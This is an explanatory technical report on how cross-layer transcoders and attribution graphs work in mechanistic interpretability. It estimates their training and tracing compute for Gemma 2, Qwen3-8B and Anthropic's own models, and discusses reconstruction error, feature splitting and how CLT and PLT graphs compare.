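# The compute cost of cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

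## What cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs are, and where they use compute

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a large, sparsely active network trained to imitate part of a language model. Its units are usually easier to interpret than the model's own neurons. Researchers can use these units to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps between one prompt and the word the model outputs. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to reverse-engineer neural networks from their internals. Anthropic developed it, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a small research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

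The method uses compute first to train the transcoder on a large body of text, and then to build an attribution graph for each prompt studied.

### The model underneath

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words and special characters) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. For each token in the prompt, it keeps a list of *d* numbers called the residual stream, where *d* is the model's width. The list starts as an embedding, a vector that represents the token, and then passes through *L* layers, where *L* is the model's depth.

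Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part. Attention moves information between token positions: it computes a set of weights, the attention pattern, that fix how much each position takes from the positions before it. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of neurons that works on each position separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the layer as two additions, given here in simplified notation:

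$$x_{mid} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{next} = x_{mid} + \text{MLP}(x_{mid})$$

Both parts add to the stream without overwriting it. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added, so a researcher can ask how much each contributed. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score per possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

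### From neurons to features

MLP neurons are poor units for that accounting because most of them are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. Superposition seems to be part of the cause. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it cannot give each concept its own neuron.

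Sparse dictionary learning is a way around this. Researchers train a second network with far more units than the model's width and limit how many can be active at once. The number of units is often 32 times the width or more, according to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the open-source library of that name. These units, called features, are each active on few tokens, and many match something a person can name, such as a particular word, a sentiment or a step in an argument. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active, so the labels are rough.

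The dictionary size of such a set of features is the total number of features over all layers. Its L0 is the average number of features active on one token, summed over all layers unless a per-layer figure is stated. Ameisen and colleagues worked with dictionaries of up to tens of millions of features, of which roughly one or two hundred are active on a given token.

The best-known sparse dictionaries are sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which reconstruct a model's activations at one point from those same activations. An SAE therefore describes what the model represents at that point, but not how the MLP computed it. Connecting an SAE feature before an MLP to one after it still requires working through the neurons in between. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP's computation.

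### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

The simpler design is the per-layer transcoder (PLT), one sparse network for each MLP layer. Templeton and others had proposed the idea earlier, and Dunefsky and colleagues were the ones who worked it out and tested it, on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. For an MLP input *x*, the PLT computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

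ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{enc}$), which determines how active the feature is, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{dec}$), which the feature adds to the output when active.

Transcoders do not seem to sacrifice quality for this. In a blind comparison on one layer of the model Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, against 38 for an SAE. The sample was small, and the researchers did the rating themselves. But *DifFRACT* (2026) reports a similar result for a very different model, the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], where transcoders reconstructed MLP outputs about as well as SAEs or slightly better at equal L0 in all six settings tested.

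PLTs have a drawback for tracing. Models often carry the same information through many layers and amplify it on the way, and a PLT needs a new feature for it in each layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path in the PLT graph in which every step was a Copenhagen feature.

In a CLT, a feature still reads from the residual stream at one layer but writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The Copenhagen chain collapsed into features in layer 1. With $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations there are

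$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

and the CLT's reconstruction of that layer's MLP output is a sum over the features of all layers up to and including it:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. The notation $\ell' \to \ell$ marks the decoder from the features of layer $\ell'$ to the output of layer $\ell$. Every such pair of layers has its own decoder matrix, so a CLT has many more decoder parameters than a PLT with the same number of features.

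Training minimises the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the true MLP output, summed over all layers. The sparsity loss penalises each active feature according to its activation multiplied by the length of its decoder vectors. A tanh function flattens the penalty at high values, so a very active feature is penalised little more than a moderately active one, and the loss approximates a count of active features. A coefficient weights the sparsity loss against the reconstruction loss. Raising it lowers L0 but makes the reconstruction worse.

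Because the decoder equation sums over layers, the reconstruction at layer 10 depends on features from layers 1 to 10, so all layers have to train together. But a PLT can be trained one layer at a time, as Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point out in an August 2025 joint post by five research organisations.

The shorter paths may also have a drawback. If the original model passes Copenhagen from layer to layer and the CLT does it in one jump, the CLT reaches the right output by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk, so they test their graphs against the original model.

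### The replacement model and its graph

Replacing the MLP outputs with the transcoder's reconstructions produces a replacement model, which runs like the original but with features in place of neurons. The reconstructions are imperfect, and their errors compound from layer to layer. To study a particular prompt, researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each true MLP output and its reconstruction, and add that difference back as a constant. Each constant becomes an error node, one for every layer and token position. With these corrections, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

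Researchers also freeze the attention patterns and the residual stream's normalisation factors at their values from the original run, which makes the graph tractable. Attention is nonlinear because its pattern depends on the residual stream. With the patterns and factors fixed, attention and normalisation become linear. The features have already replaced the MLP neurons, which were the other source of nonlinearity, so the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. Before that threshold, a feature's value is a sum of contributions from everything upstream, and a researcher can calculate each contribution exactly.

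The contribution of a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ measures how well its decoder vectors, carried along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads, line up with the target's encoder vector. Suppose the source has an activation of 4 and the weight is 0.5. Then it adds 2 to the target's value before the threshold.

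An attribution graph collects these contributions for one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features at each position, the error nodes, and the logits of the most likely next tokens. Its edges are the direct effects $A_{s \to t}$. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph before they read it.

An error node has no incoming edges, so the explanation stops there. The replacement score is the share of the output's input that traces back to prompt tokens rather than to error nodes. To compute it, one takes the absolute value of every edge, rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and follows all paths back from the output. If an output gets 60% of its input from a feature and 40% from an error node, and that feature gets 75% of its input from a token and 25% from another error node, the score is 0.6 × 0.75 =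 0.45.

A graph with a low score can fail to explain the behavior being studied. Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a malware request disguised with scrambled capitals and spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the graph could not show where the refusal began.

Freezing attention leaves a different gap, since the graph shows what information attention moved but not why. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but it didn't show how the model chose 1945. OpenMOSS, a research group, has since added an interpretable replacement for attention, and Neuronpedia, a website for making and sharing attribution graphs, now supports graphs of that kind.

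### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In the standard small example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin" when given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Lindsey and colleagues grouped the features in the prompt's attribution graph by meaning. Features for Dallas feed features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" feed a group that promotes naming some capital city. The Texas features and the capital-city group both feed features that promote the output "Austin". A shortcut from Dallas to Austin also bypasses Texas, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised association.

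The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppressed groups of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

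Hanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters. Before the intervention, "Austin" was the most likely answer, at 44%. After they multiplied the Texas activations by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values, "Sacramento" became the most likely, at 30%. These changes push the features well outside their normal range. The results show that the Texas features matter to the answer, but they are weaker evidence that the graph's effect sizes are accurate.

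Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so getting one useful graph probably takes several times the compute of producing one graph.

### Two costs, and the units for them

Training a CLT uses compute once per model and dictionary, first to run the language model over a large body of text and collect its activations, and then to fit the transcoder to them. A CLT reads one model's residual stream and is trained to reproduce the outputs of that model's MLPs, so a different model generally needs a new training run, as does a larger dictionary for the same model. Ameisen and colleagues describe this compute as spent up front and amortised over later use. Anyone who downloads a published transcoder can skip the training.

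Tracing uses compute on every prompt. The software runs the prompt through the model to find the active features, then works backwards from the output and from those features to find what contributed to each. Each target node requires one backward pass, which runs through the network in reverse and computes the effect of all earlier nodes on that target. A graph explains the choice of a single next token, or of a few candidates for it, so explaining a long reply would take a separate graph for every token of interest.

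Researchers measure both costs in FLOPs, or floating-point operations: single additions or multiplications of the kind that neural networks consist of. (The similar-looking FLOP/s is a speed, operations per second.) For training there is a common rule of thumb:

$$\text{training FLOPs} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, for 2 operations. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute, because it calculates how the loss depends on both the activations and the parameters. This adds 4 operations, for a total of 6. The rule assumes that every parameter is used for every token. Most features in a transcoder are inactive most of the time, so software that skips them can use fewer operations. The factor of 6 does not apply to tracing, because tracing does not change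 any parameters.

This report measures machine time in H100-hours. An H100-hour is one hour on one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre GPU. The chip's peak for dense 16-bit arithmetic is about 10^15 operations per second. Real training runs fall short of that peak. At half of it, the efficiency that Ameisen and colleagues assume, an hour yields about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOPs. By the rule, training a transcoder with one billion parameters on one billion tokens would take 6 × 10^18 FLOPs, or a little over three H100-hours. This estimate excludes the language model's own forward passes, and it does not account for whether the parameters fit in one GPU's memory or how fast the activations can reach it.

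## Anthropic's estimate for Gemma 2: how depth, width and dictionary size set the training cost

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the compute needed to train a CLT for two of Google's open models in an appendix on implementation. For Gemma 2 2B, they assume 2 million features and 1 billion training tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^20 FLOPs, or about 210 H100-hours. For Gemma 2 9B, they assume 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, which gives 6.9 × 10^21 FLOPs, or about 3,844 H100-hours. The transcoder for the 9B model takes 18 times as much compute to train, although the model has three and a half times as many parameters.

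Both figures are rough, and each covers a single run. The hours assume that the GPUs work at half their peak speed, but a measured run on Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller open model, reached less than half. The appendix gives only the totals, but simple arithmetic comes close to reproducing them.

### Deriving the estimates

Let *F* be the total number of features, *L* the number of layers, *d* the model's width and *T* the number of training tokens. Each feature has one encoder vector of *d* numbers, and a decoder vector of the same length for every MLP output it writes to. A feature in layer $\ell$ writes to that layer and every later one, so it has $L - \ell + 1$ decoder vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature in the first layer has 26 decoder vectors and a feature in the last layer has one.

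If every layer has the same number of features, the average is $(L+1)/2$ decoder vectors per feature. The CLT's parameter count is then

$$P \approx F \cdot d \cdot \left(1 + \frac{L+1}{2}\right)$$

where the 1 stands for the encoder vector. The usual 6 FLOPs per parameter per token give the training cost:

$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot T$$

This is the cost of dense training, which does not skip inactive features.

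The dimensions come from *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024), Google DeepMind's technical report on the models.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers (*L*) | 26 | 42 |
| Width (*d*) | 2,304 | 3,584 |
| Features (*F*) | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens (*T*) | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| CLT parameters, by the formula | 67 billion | 403 billion |
| Training FLOPs, by the formula | 4.0 × 10^20 | 7.3 × 10^21 |
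| Training FLOPs, Anthropic's estimate | 3.8 × 10^20 | 6.9 × 10^21 |

The formula's estimate is 5 to 6% too high in both cases, and the encoder may explain part of the gap. The factor of 6 includes computing gradients for a network's input, but the CLT's input comes from a language model whose weights stay fixed, so those gradients are unnecessary. Leaving them out removes 2 of the 6 operations for each encoder parameter and narrows the gap to between 3 and 4%.

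The ratio between the two estimates is a better test, because any constant factor cancels. Anthropic's figures differ by a factor of 18.2, and the formula gives 18.1. Without a depth term, the formula would give 11.7, so the published estimates almost certainly include one.

### Memory, network and storage

The parameter counts in the table and the figures derived from them are calculated, not published. By these counts, the transcoder for Gemma 2 2B is about 26 times the size of the model, and the one for Gemma 2 9B is about 44 times the size of its model, counting each model's embeddings.

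At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights take up 134 GB for the 2B model's CLT and about 800 GB for the 9B model's. Training needs much more memory. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages for every parameter. A common setup stores these as 32-bit numbers, along with a 16-bit weight, a 32-bit copy of that weight and a 16-bit gradient. That adds up to 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.1 TB for the 2B model's CLT and 6.5 TB for the 9B model's.

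An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the smaller CLT would need at least 14 of them and the larger one at least 81, not counting memory for the activations. With that many GPUs, at half of peak speed, the smaller run would take about 15 hours and the larger one about two days. A single H100 could do the smaller run's arithmetic in nine days, but it doesn't have enough memory to hold the transcoder.

Splitting a CLT over many GPUs creates network traffic. Ameisen and colleagues gave each GPU a share of the features. Each GPU computes its own features' contribution to the prediction, and an all-reduce operation sums these contributions across all the GPUs. Because a CLT feature can write to many layers, each GPU has to send a partial prediction for all of those layers. The researchers estimate that a CLT needs *L* times as much network bandwidth per GPU as a PLT for the same number of FLOPs per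 GPU, so they advise spending more time on optimizing network operations.

The training data also takes a lot of storage. For every token, a CLT needs the input and output of every MLP. In Gemma 2 2B that is 52 vectors of 2,304 numbers, or about 240 KB at 16-bit precision, so a billion tokens take up 240 TB. The same calculation for the 9B model gives 1.8 petabytes. Anthropic stored its activations in a distributed file system and loaded them during training.

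Other groups avoid the storage by running the language model during training. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a setup at ByteDance, which trained CLTs on the open model Qwen3-8B using a small, continually refilled buffer of activations. Running the language model adds little computation. At 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, the forward passes would add 1.4% to the estimate for Gemma 2 2B and 0.8% to the one for Gemma 2 9B. The share rises if the software discards tokens, and Zhuo and colleagues kept at most 512 tokens from each text so that every batch would mix many texts.

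### Growth with depth

The training cost is proportional to each of the number of features, the width and the number of tokens. The effect of depth is more complicated, and a comparison with per-layer transcoders shows where it comes from.

Each PLT feature has only one decoder vector, so a CLT with the same number of features has $(L+1)/2$ times as many decoder parameters, which is 13.5 times for Gemma 2 2B and 21.5 times for the 9B model. *One Nonlinearity Left*, a blog post that rebuilds the method on a toy scale, gives 32.5 times for a model with 64 layers. The encoders are the same size in both designs, so the ratio of total parameters is lower, at $(L+3)/4$. By the same rule, a set of PLTs with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 31 H100-hours, roughly a seventh of the compute for the CLT.

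This ratio applies when the CLT and the PLTs have the same number of features. With the same compute, a researcher could train PLTs with seven times as many features. Ameisen and colleagues report that CLTs still did as well as PLTs or better when both used equal compute, depending on the metric.

Training compute grows roughly linearly with depth if the CLT's total number of features is fixed, and roughly quadratically if the number per layer is fixed. Suppose Gemma 2 2B had 52 layers instead of 26, at the same width. If the CLT's 2 million features were spread across the 52 layers, each feature would have about twice as many decoder vectors, and training would take 1.9 times as much compute. If the CLT kept the same number of features in each layer, the total number of features would also double, and training would take 3.8 times as much compute.

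Papers that describe the cost as quadratic are referring to the second case. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which presents Google's sparse dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models, states that both the parameters and the naive FLOPs of multi-layer dictionaries grow with the square of the number of layers. Zhuo and colleagues say the same of the decoder and cite the resulting compute cost as a reason for not training anything larger.

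A sparse kernel, a GPU routine that skips the multiplications for inactive features, can remove much of this growth in FLOPs. Ameisen and colleagues had not built one but estimated that it could in principle cut a CLT's FLOPs by a factor of up to *L*/2. For Gemma 2 2B, removing the decoder's share entirely would leave the encoder's 2.8 × 10^19 FLOPs, about 15 H100-hours. McDougall and colleagues used sparse kernels and report that their effective FLOPs grew about linearly with depth.

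The savings in time are smaller than the savings in FLOPs. In Zhuo and colleagues' tests on 128 GPUs, sparse decoding cut a training step from 1.025 to 0.355 seconds, a speedup of 2.9 times on a 36-layer model, for which *L*/2 is 18. More than half of the reduction came from dividing the decoder among the GPUs differently, which alone cut the step to 0.552 seconds with the multiplications still dense. Skipping the inactive features then gave a further speedup of about 1.6 times.

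Sparse kernels also don't reduce the number of parameters. Every decoder vector still has to be in some GPU's memory, because any token might activate its feature. McDougall and colleagues therefore split the decoder weights over many devices.

### Compared with pretraining the model

Anthropic's estimates for training the CLTs are 1.2% of the compute used to train the 2B model itself and 1.6% of that used to train the 9B model. According to *Gemma 2*, Google trained the 2B model on 2 trillion tokens and the 9B model on 8 trillion, which comes to 3.1 × 10^22 and 4.4 × 10^23 FLOPs at six FLOPs per parameter per token. The transcoders are dozens of times larger than the models, but they train on only one token for every two or three thousand used to train the models.

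The true shares are probably lower, because both models learned by distillation, which means they trained to match the output probabilities of a larger "teacher" model. The 9B model's teacher appears to have been the 27B version. If it ran once on each of the 8 trillion tokens, that alone would add 4.4 × 10^23 FLOPs and lower the CLT's share to about 0.8%.

Depth has surprisingly little effect on the share when the total number of features is fixed. Each layer of these two models has about $15d^2$ parameters, so the layers together have about $15Ld^2$. A CLT has roughly $FdL/2$. With *D* for the number of pretraining tokens, the share is about

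$$\frac{F d L / 2}{15 L d^2} \cdot \frac{T}{D} = \frac{F}{30\,d} \cdot \frac{T}{D}$$

and *L* has dropped out. A deeper model gives every feature more outputs to write to, but the model itself becomes more expensive at nearly the same rate. The cancellation isn't exact, since neither the CLT's encoder nor the model's embedding matrix grows with depth. In the example of a 52-layer Gemma 2 2B with 2 million features, and the same numbers of tokens, the share would go from 1.2% to 1.3%. With a fixed number of features per layer it would reach 2.6%.

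The share depends just as heavily on *D*, which has nothing to do with the transcoder. Google trained these models on far more tokens than the compute-optimal number, which is the number that gives the best model for a fixed compute budget. *Gemma 2* describes 500 billion tokens as ten times the optimal number for a model of 2 billion parameters. If Google had trained the 2B model on only the optimal 50 billion tokens, the same CLT would have taken about half as much compute as pretraining. The share of 1 or 2% therefore applies to small models with very long training runs, and it may not hold for other models.

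### Choosing the number of features and tokens

The formulas leave *F* and *T* open, and a researcher can make a CLT almost arbitrarily cheap or expensive by changing them.

Anthropic's choices for *F* give each layer about 33 times as many features as the model's width. For Gemma 2 2B, two million features over 26 layers is about 77,000 per layer. For Gemma 2 9B, five million over 42 layers is about 119,000 per layer. The appendix doesn't state this ratio as a rule. The size assumed for the 2B model is close to what others have trained. *Circuit Tracer Transcoders*, by Hanna and Piotrowski, lists a CLT for that model with 98,000 features in its first layer, which would make about 2.5 million in total if all layers are alike.

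If the number of features per layer is a fixed multiple of the width, the ratio of the CLT's size to the model's grows with depth. At 33 times the width, this ratio roughly equals the number of layers. It is 26 for a 26-layer model and 44 for a 42-layer model. A model with 100 layers would need a CLT more than 100 times its size.

For *T*, Ameisen and colleagues increase the number of training steps slightly less than proportionally with the number of features. They call this a rough best guess from earlier experiments, and their Gemma estimates depart from it a little, using 500 tokens per feature for the smaller model and 600 for the larger. Under the rule, if the batch size stays the same, a dictionary with twice as many features also trains on nearly twice as many tokens, so it takes almost four times as much compute. The dictionaries they trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku span a hundredfold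 range of sizes, which would then mean a range of several thousandfold in compute.

If features grow in proportion to width times depth, and tokens in proportion to features, the training cost grows roughly with the cube of width times depth. Doubling both dimensions of a model would then multiply the CLT's cost by about 64. Pretraining the model would also cost about 64 times as much if its training tokens grew in proportion to its parameters, so on these assumptions the CLT's cost relative to pretraining would stay about the same as models grow.

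Zhuo and colleagues instead set *T* to 3.2 billion tokens for every CLT, whatever its size, because the reconstruction loss had levelled off by then. Their largest dictionaries had 32,768 features in each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, or 1.2 million in total. That works out to about 2,700 tokens per feature, around five times Anthropic's figure. With Qwen3-8B's width of 4,096, the formulas give 94 billion parameters and 1.8 × 10^21 dense FLOPs, or about 1,000 H100-hours at half of peak. At Anthropic's 500 tokens per feature, the same CLT would need less than a fifth of that compute. Neither group shows that its figure is right for producing useful graphs, so this choice alone could easily put an estimate for a new model off by a factor of five.

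They also measured how the fraction of variance unexplained, the share of the variation in the MLP outputs that the CLT fails to reproduce, changed as the dictionary grew from 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer. It scaled as the dictionary size to the power −0.16, so each doubling removed about 11% of the remaining error. If the trend continued far beyond this fourfold range, halving the error would take about 76 times as many features. Training would then take about 76 times as much compute with a fixed number of tokens, and several thousand times as much under Anthropic's rule.

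Raising L0, the number of active features, reduces the error with less training compute, since L0 does not appear in the formula for dense training compute. Doubling it lowered the error by about 9% in the same study. However, attribution graphs then take more compute, because every additional active feature is another node to trace in each graph.

None of these figures includes failed or exploratory runs. A run can fail because of a poorly chosen learning rate, for example. Ameisen and colleagues set theirs roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the training FLOPs, which would make it about four times lower for the 9B model's CLT than for the 2B model's. McDougall and colleagues instead used the same learning rate for all their runs.

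The sparsity penalty is harder to set, because researchers can't predict the L0 a given coefficient will produce. Zhuo and colleagues aimed for 360 active features with JumpReLU but got 452, even with a penalty designed to hit a target, and they needed repeated runs to tune the coefficient. Their own method avoids this tuning by keeping only the 360 highest-scoring features on each token.

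## Anthropic's runs on an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku: what larger dictionaries bought

The Gemma figures are estimates, but Ameisen and colleagues report results for CLTs trained on two of Anthropic's own models: a small 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that was in commercial use when they published in March 2025. They trained CLTs of several sizes for each model, so their results show what the extra features and training improved.

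| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary sizes | 300,000 to 10 million | 300,000 to 30 million |
| Training data | Pretraining text | Pretraining and fine-tuning data |
| Training tokens, largest run | About 3 billion | About 16 billion |
| Tokens per feature, largest run | About 300 | About 530 |
| Reconstruction error, largest run | About 11.5% | 21.7% |
| L0, largest run | 88 | 235 |

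The largest Haiku run used more tokens per feature than the largest 18-layer run, with three times as many features but more than five times as many tokens. So the researchers' rule that training steps grow slightly more slowly than features probably describes CLTs of different sizes for one model, and it doesn't predict how many tokens a different model needs.

### What the runs cost

Ameisen and colleagues don't report FLOPs or GPU-hours for any of these runs, and they omit some of the numbers needed to calculate them.

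For the 18-layer model, only the width *d* is missing. The model has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLT has 17 layers, and each feature has nine decoder vectors on average plus one encoder vector. With 10 million features, that makes $10^8 d$ parameters. Training them on 3 billion tokens takes

$$6 \times 10^8 d \times 3 \times 10^9 = 1.8 \times 10^{18}\, d \ \text{FLOPs}$$

At half of peak speed, that is roughly one H100-hour for every unit of the model's width.

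Anthropic has not disclosed Haiku's width or depth, so these estimates assume, purely for illustration, that it has the same dimensions as Gemma 2 9B. The largest Haiku run used 6 times as many features and 5.3 times as many tokens as Anthropic assumed for Gemma 2 9B, so it would have taken 32 times as much compute, or about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOPs (120,000 H100-hours). The CLT would have 2.4 trillion parameters, and training it at 16 bytes per parameter would need the memory of at least 480 H100s. These figures could easily be several times too high or too low, depending on Haiku's real dimensions.

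The smaller runs probably added little to the total compute. For the 18-layer model, the researchers trained CLTs with 300,000, 1 million, 3 million and 10 million features. If tokens grew almost in proportion to features, the three smaller CLTs together took about a tenth as much compute as the largest. A group that has enough compute to train one large CLT can therefore also train a series of smaller ones first, to check whether quality is still improving with size.

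### Reconstruction error and interpretability

The reconstruction error in the table is the normalised error in the predicted MLP outputs, averaged over the layers. On the 18-layer model, the researchers used the same sparsity penalty for every dictionary size. The error fell as the dictionary grew, while L0 stayed roughly constant. On Haiku, L0 rose with dictionary size under a fixed penalty, so they raised the penalty for larger dictionaries. Both the error and L0 then fell as the dictionary grew.

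Haiku's largest CLT still has almost twice the error of the largest 18-layer CLT, even though it has three times as many features and uses 2.7 times as many on each token. This may be partly because Haiku represents more concepts. Ameisen and colleagues attribute some of the error in their CLTs to dictionaries that are too small to hold a feature for every concept the model represents.

If so, closing the gap with more features alone could take a lot of compute. If the error fell with dictionary size as slowly as Zhuo and colleagues measured on Qwen3-8B, cutting it from 21.7% to 11.5% at the same L0 would take about 50 times as many features, or 1.6 billion. This is a long extrapolation from a different model, so it gives only a rough idea of how slowly the error might fall.

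The researchers also wanted to know whether larger dictionaries have more interpretable features. They used two automated tests with Claude as the judge, which Ameisen and colleagues call the sort and contrastive evaluations:

- In the sort evaluation, Claude sees the passages on which each of two random features is most active. It then sees further passages that activate only one of the two, and has to guess which feature they belong to.
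- In the contrastive evaluation, Claude first writes pairs of prompts that are alike except in one key respect. For each feature that is active on only one prompt of a pair, Claude sees examples of the feature's activity elsewhere and guesses which of the two prompts activated it.

Random guessing would score 50% on both tests. Scores rose with dictionary size on both models, but the larger CLTs also trained for more steps, so the results don't separate the benefit of more features from that of more training.

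The tests also measure something fairly narrow, because telling two random features apart is much easier than saying exactly what one feature does. Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes when they interpreted two-digit addition features from text examples alone, which they discovered by plotting the features' activity on all 10,000 possible sums. For instance, they had thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

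### Running the model on its features alone

A more demanding test is to replace every MLP output with the CLT's reconstruction, without correcting for errors, and see whether the model still predicts the same next token. With the largest 18-layer CLT, the model did so on 50% of prompts, and agreement improved with dictionary size.

That figure depends heavily on how Ameisen and colleagues chose the prompts. They sampled passages and target tokens at random from a public dataset, but kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with a confidence below 80%. The upper limit removes easy tokens, such as the second half of a common word, so agreement on ordinary text, which has many of them, would probably be higher. Because the original model is right on every prompt in the sample, each disagreement is also a mistake, and the replacement model's accuracy is 50% compared with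 the original's 100%.

A CLT with an error of only 11.5% gets half of these tokens wrong because the errors of 17 layers accumulate, and a single bad one can be enough to change the output. The CLT was also trained on the original model's residual stream, but in this test it reads a stream that its own earlier errors have altered.

Attribution graphs avoid this problem because they use the local replacement model, which adds the errors back in. The 50% therefore measures how much of the model's behaviour the features can reproduce without those errors added, not the share of prompts for which a graph is useful. It also shows that there is a lot of room to improve the CLT.

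### What got worse with size

Larger dictionaries have narrower features, a problem known as feature splitting. To see how much splitting had occurred, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". Each feature they found for saying "during" was active on only some of the prompts, and these features seemed to become less general as the CLT grew.

A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases that a more general one should cover. For example, a general feature for U.S. cities could end up covering only "U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles", so a researcher tracing a prompt about New York would not see it.

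Splitting makes the graphs harder to read. The researchers grouped related features by hand, as with the Texas features in the Dallas example. They describe this as labour-intensive and say it probably loses information. Splitting also makes it harder to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism, because different members of a group may be active on each. A smaller CLT would have less splitting, but it would also capture less of the model's computation. The largest dictionary a team can train may therefore not be the best one for a given question.

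Larger CLTs also seem to imitate the model's internal mechanisms slightly less well. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change to the activations of the original 18-layer model and the local replacement model, then comparing how the change spread through later layers. They kept attention patterns frozen in both models. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

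The two models then diverged more with each layer. The direction of the effects gradually became less accurate, and was slightly less accurate with larger dictionaries. The size of the effects could be badly wrong, again more so with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation factors cause the errors in size, because normalisation in the original model would adjust to the change. If they are right, a bigger CLT wouldn't fix those errors.

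The graphs are more accurate over short distances. On 20 prompts, the researchers switched off each feature in the graph in turn and measured how much the activations of later features changed. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. This is reasonably good evidence for individual links in a graph, but much weaker evidence for long chains of links.

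### CLT and PLT graphs compared

For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues also trained sets of PLTs with the same total numbers of features as the CLTs. They compared the attribution graphs on only 260 short passages because generating graphs takes a lot of compute. Switching from PLTs to a CLT improved graph scores the most. Adding features also helped a great deal, but with diminishing returns.

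They illustrate the difference with two example prompts, one for path length and another for the scores. Both use dictionaries with 10 million features.

| | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length, on an analogy about capitals | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score, on a prompt that ends in "telephone" | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score, on the same "telephone" prompt | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Path length is the average number of edges on the paths between a prompt token and the output, with stronger paths counting for more. Shorter paths are easier to follow and have fewer places where a missing feature can break them.

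The completeness score looks at each node separately. Ameisen and colleagues define it as the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens rather than from error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. Take the small example from earlier, where the output got 60% of its input from a feature and that feature got 75% of its own input from a token. The output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.6, so the completeness score is

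$$\frac{1 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.75}{1 + 0.6} \approx 0.66$$

The replacement score for the same graph was 0.45. It is lower because it counts only paths from the prompt to the output that contain no error nodes.

The difference in path length explains why the CLT and the PLTs have nearly the same completeness but very different replacement scores. If each step keeps a share *s* of its input free of errors, a path of *n* steps keeps about $s^n$. Using the completeness scores for *s* and the path lengths for *n* gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 for the CLT and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 for the PLTs. Both are close to the reported replacement scores, even though the path lengths come from a different prompt. If the PLT paths had been as short as the CLT's, the PLT result would be 0.56.

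On these examples, then, almost all of the CLT's advantage seems to come from its shorter paths rather than from better reconstruction at each step. The advantage is real only if those shorter paths are faithful to the original model.

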